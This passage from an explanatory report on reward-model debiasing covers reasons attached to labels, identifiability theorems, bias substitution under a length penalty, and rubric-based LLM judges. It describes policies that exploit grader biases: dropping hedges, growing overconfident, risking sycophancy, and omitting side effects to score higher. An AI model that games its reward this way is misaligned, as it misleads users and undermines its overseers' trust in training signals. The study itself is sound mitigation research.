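But the network learns φ during training, so it could represent colour along the direction for "larger". Training on several tasks at once discourages this, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. With camera images as input, training on four tasks without reasons raised accuracy on the Pull task with swapped colours from 5.3% to 58.7%, and adding reasons raised it to 98.0%. With numerical inputs, however, adding reasons lowered accuracy on the same task from 90.7% to 86.0%.

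Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of labels while training on two tasks with numerical inputs. These are the accuracies with swapped colours:

| Labels per task | Pick up, no reasons | Pick up, with reasons | Place, no reasons | Place, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
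| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

Adding labels without reasons helped slowly and unevenly. On the picking task, 2,000 of them helped less than 200 labels with reasons. Judges may not need to explain every choice, since giving reasons for only a quarter of 1,000 labels produced accuracies of 78.3% and 94.0%. Policies trained on rewards learned from labels with reasons also succeeded more often when the colours were swapped, though only in simulation.

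With this method, the judge names the feature that matters, so nobody has to suspect in advance that the reward model might rely on colour. But a program supplied all the reasons, and they were always right, whereas people can be mistaken about their reasons. Someone who prefers an answer because it is long may sincerely write that it was more thorough. Training on that explanation would direct the reward model towards whatever the language model associates with thoroughness, which could well include length.

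### Assuming that judges have different biases

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat each text as the product of hidden factors, such as accuracy or politeness, which a reward model could use in place of the text. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the data are enough to separate the spurious factors from the others.

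Their Theorem 1 applies when developers can name and measure a suspect feature, such as length. If the spurious factors vary enough with length, and the text contains enough information to recover all the factors, the method can recover the factors that are statistically independent of length. A reward model that uses only these factors can't favour long answers, but it also can't use good qualities that are correlated with length, such as thoroughness.

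Theorem 2 uses the differences between judges, so nobody has to name a feature. Suppose one judge's ratings depend on accuracy, clarity and length, while another's depend on accuracy, clarity and formality. The theorem shows that sufficiently varied data can identify the shared factors, accuracy and clarity. It requires each judge's reward to be a weighted sum of the factors, with at least as many different sets of weights as factors. For the shared factors to be the intended ones, every judge must care about all the intended factors, and no spurious factor can influence every judge.

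Real preference data could meet some of these conditions. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment record which person gave each label. The condition on spurious factors is much less plausible for biases that almost everyone has, such as being impressed by a confident tone. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor that influences everyone would be indistinguishable from a real one.

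Recruiting more judges would make it less likely that length influences all of them, but also less likely that they all care about accuracy. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of being influenced by length and a 99% chance of caring about accuracy, independently of the others. With 10 judges, there is a 35% chance that length influences them all and a 90% chance that they all care about accuracy. With 50 judges, these chances fall to about 0.5% and 61%. The method would then almost certainly exclude length, but it would also have a 39% chance of excluding accuracy.

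The experiments on text tested only the case in which developers know which feature is suspect. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then changed how often the phrase appeared with correct answers in the test data. Their reward model's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. They didn't train a policy, so they haven't shown that the guarantee helps one.

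### When removing one bias strengthens another

A reward model can lose its preference for one spurious feature and still produce a worse policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with Llama 3.2 3B, trained by reinforcement learning against the Llama-based Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer and repeated each run with four random seeds.

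As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. But on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

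The policy probably became more confident because expressing doubt takes words. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points, and this reward model already scored hedged answers lower. A policy that drops the hedge avoids both losses. This explains the extra confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning, in which case part of the problem was that the penalty was too strong.

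Other features also correlate with length. The researchers examined 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the prompt and the model that wrote them. A length penalty could therefore also encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment.

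Ordinary tests of a reward model can't detect this kind of substitution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Theorem 3.9) constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy. In all four, the same correction to the same reward model gets identical scores on a fixed test set, even if the testers know the true reward of every test answer. Yet the results differ after optimisation. One policy improves without exploiting a different feature, and another improves while exploiting one. A third gets worse by exploiting a different feature, and the last gets worse because the correction removed something useful. The scores don't reflect these differences because the test set doesn't contain the answers that the optimised policies write.

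The researchers found an example in a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But after the adjustment, all four leading reward models favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt on a general set of questions. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation among those answers is the one that affects it.

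Comparing the policies trained before and after a correction can reveal substitution if researchers can measure the true reward and track the other spurious features. None of the 30 published methods surveyed was reported with enough information to do this. For twelve, the published results showed that the policy had improved but didn't include what else had changed. Five methods lowered the true reward in at least one setting.

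Developers who remove biases one at a time may keep creating new ones. If they correct for length and then notice overconfidence, penalising confident wording could encourage vague answers or make answers longer again. Correcting several biases at once helps only with the biases being corrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing each correction by optimising at least two different starting policies, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their responses.

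### Written rubrics

Developers could write the standard for good answers down as a rubric instead of learning it from comparisons. A language model then grades each answer against the rubric, and the grades serve as the reward. A coincidence in a preference dataset can't affect the rubric if nobody used the dataset to write it. Developers can also read the rubric and change a line they don't like, which they can't do with a reward model's weights.

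Much of the problem moves to the judge, however. A criterion such as "explains the answer clearly" requires the judge to decide what is clear, and the judge is usually a language model whose own training included preference labels. It may count headings and a confident tone as signs of clarity. Another judge might disagree, as the language models in Clifford and colleagues' experiments often did. A policy trained against either judge can learn to write the answers that this judge overrates.

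Changing a rubric can also cause bias substitution, because the theorems in *Reward Bias Substitution* cover rubric grades as well as learned rewards. A new criterion that rewards brevity could discourage hedging, as the length penalty did, unless another criterion rewards appropriate doubt and the judge applies it well.

When a program can check the criteria, the judge has much less to decide. For a leaflet about a medicine, a program could confirm that the text is under 300 words and gives the same dose as an official reference. The judge would still have to decide whether the leaflet is reassuring without being misleading. If the rubric doesn't mention side effects, a policy trained to be brief and reassuring could score higher by leaving them out.
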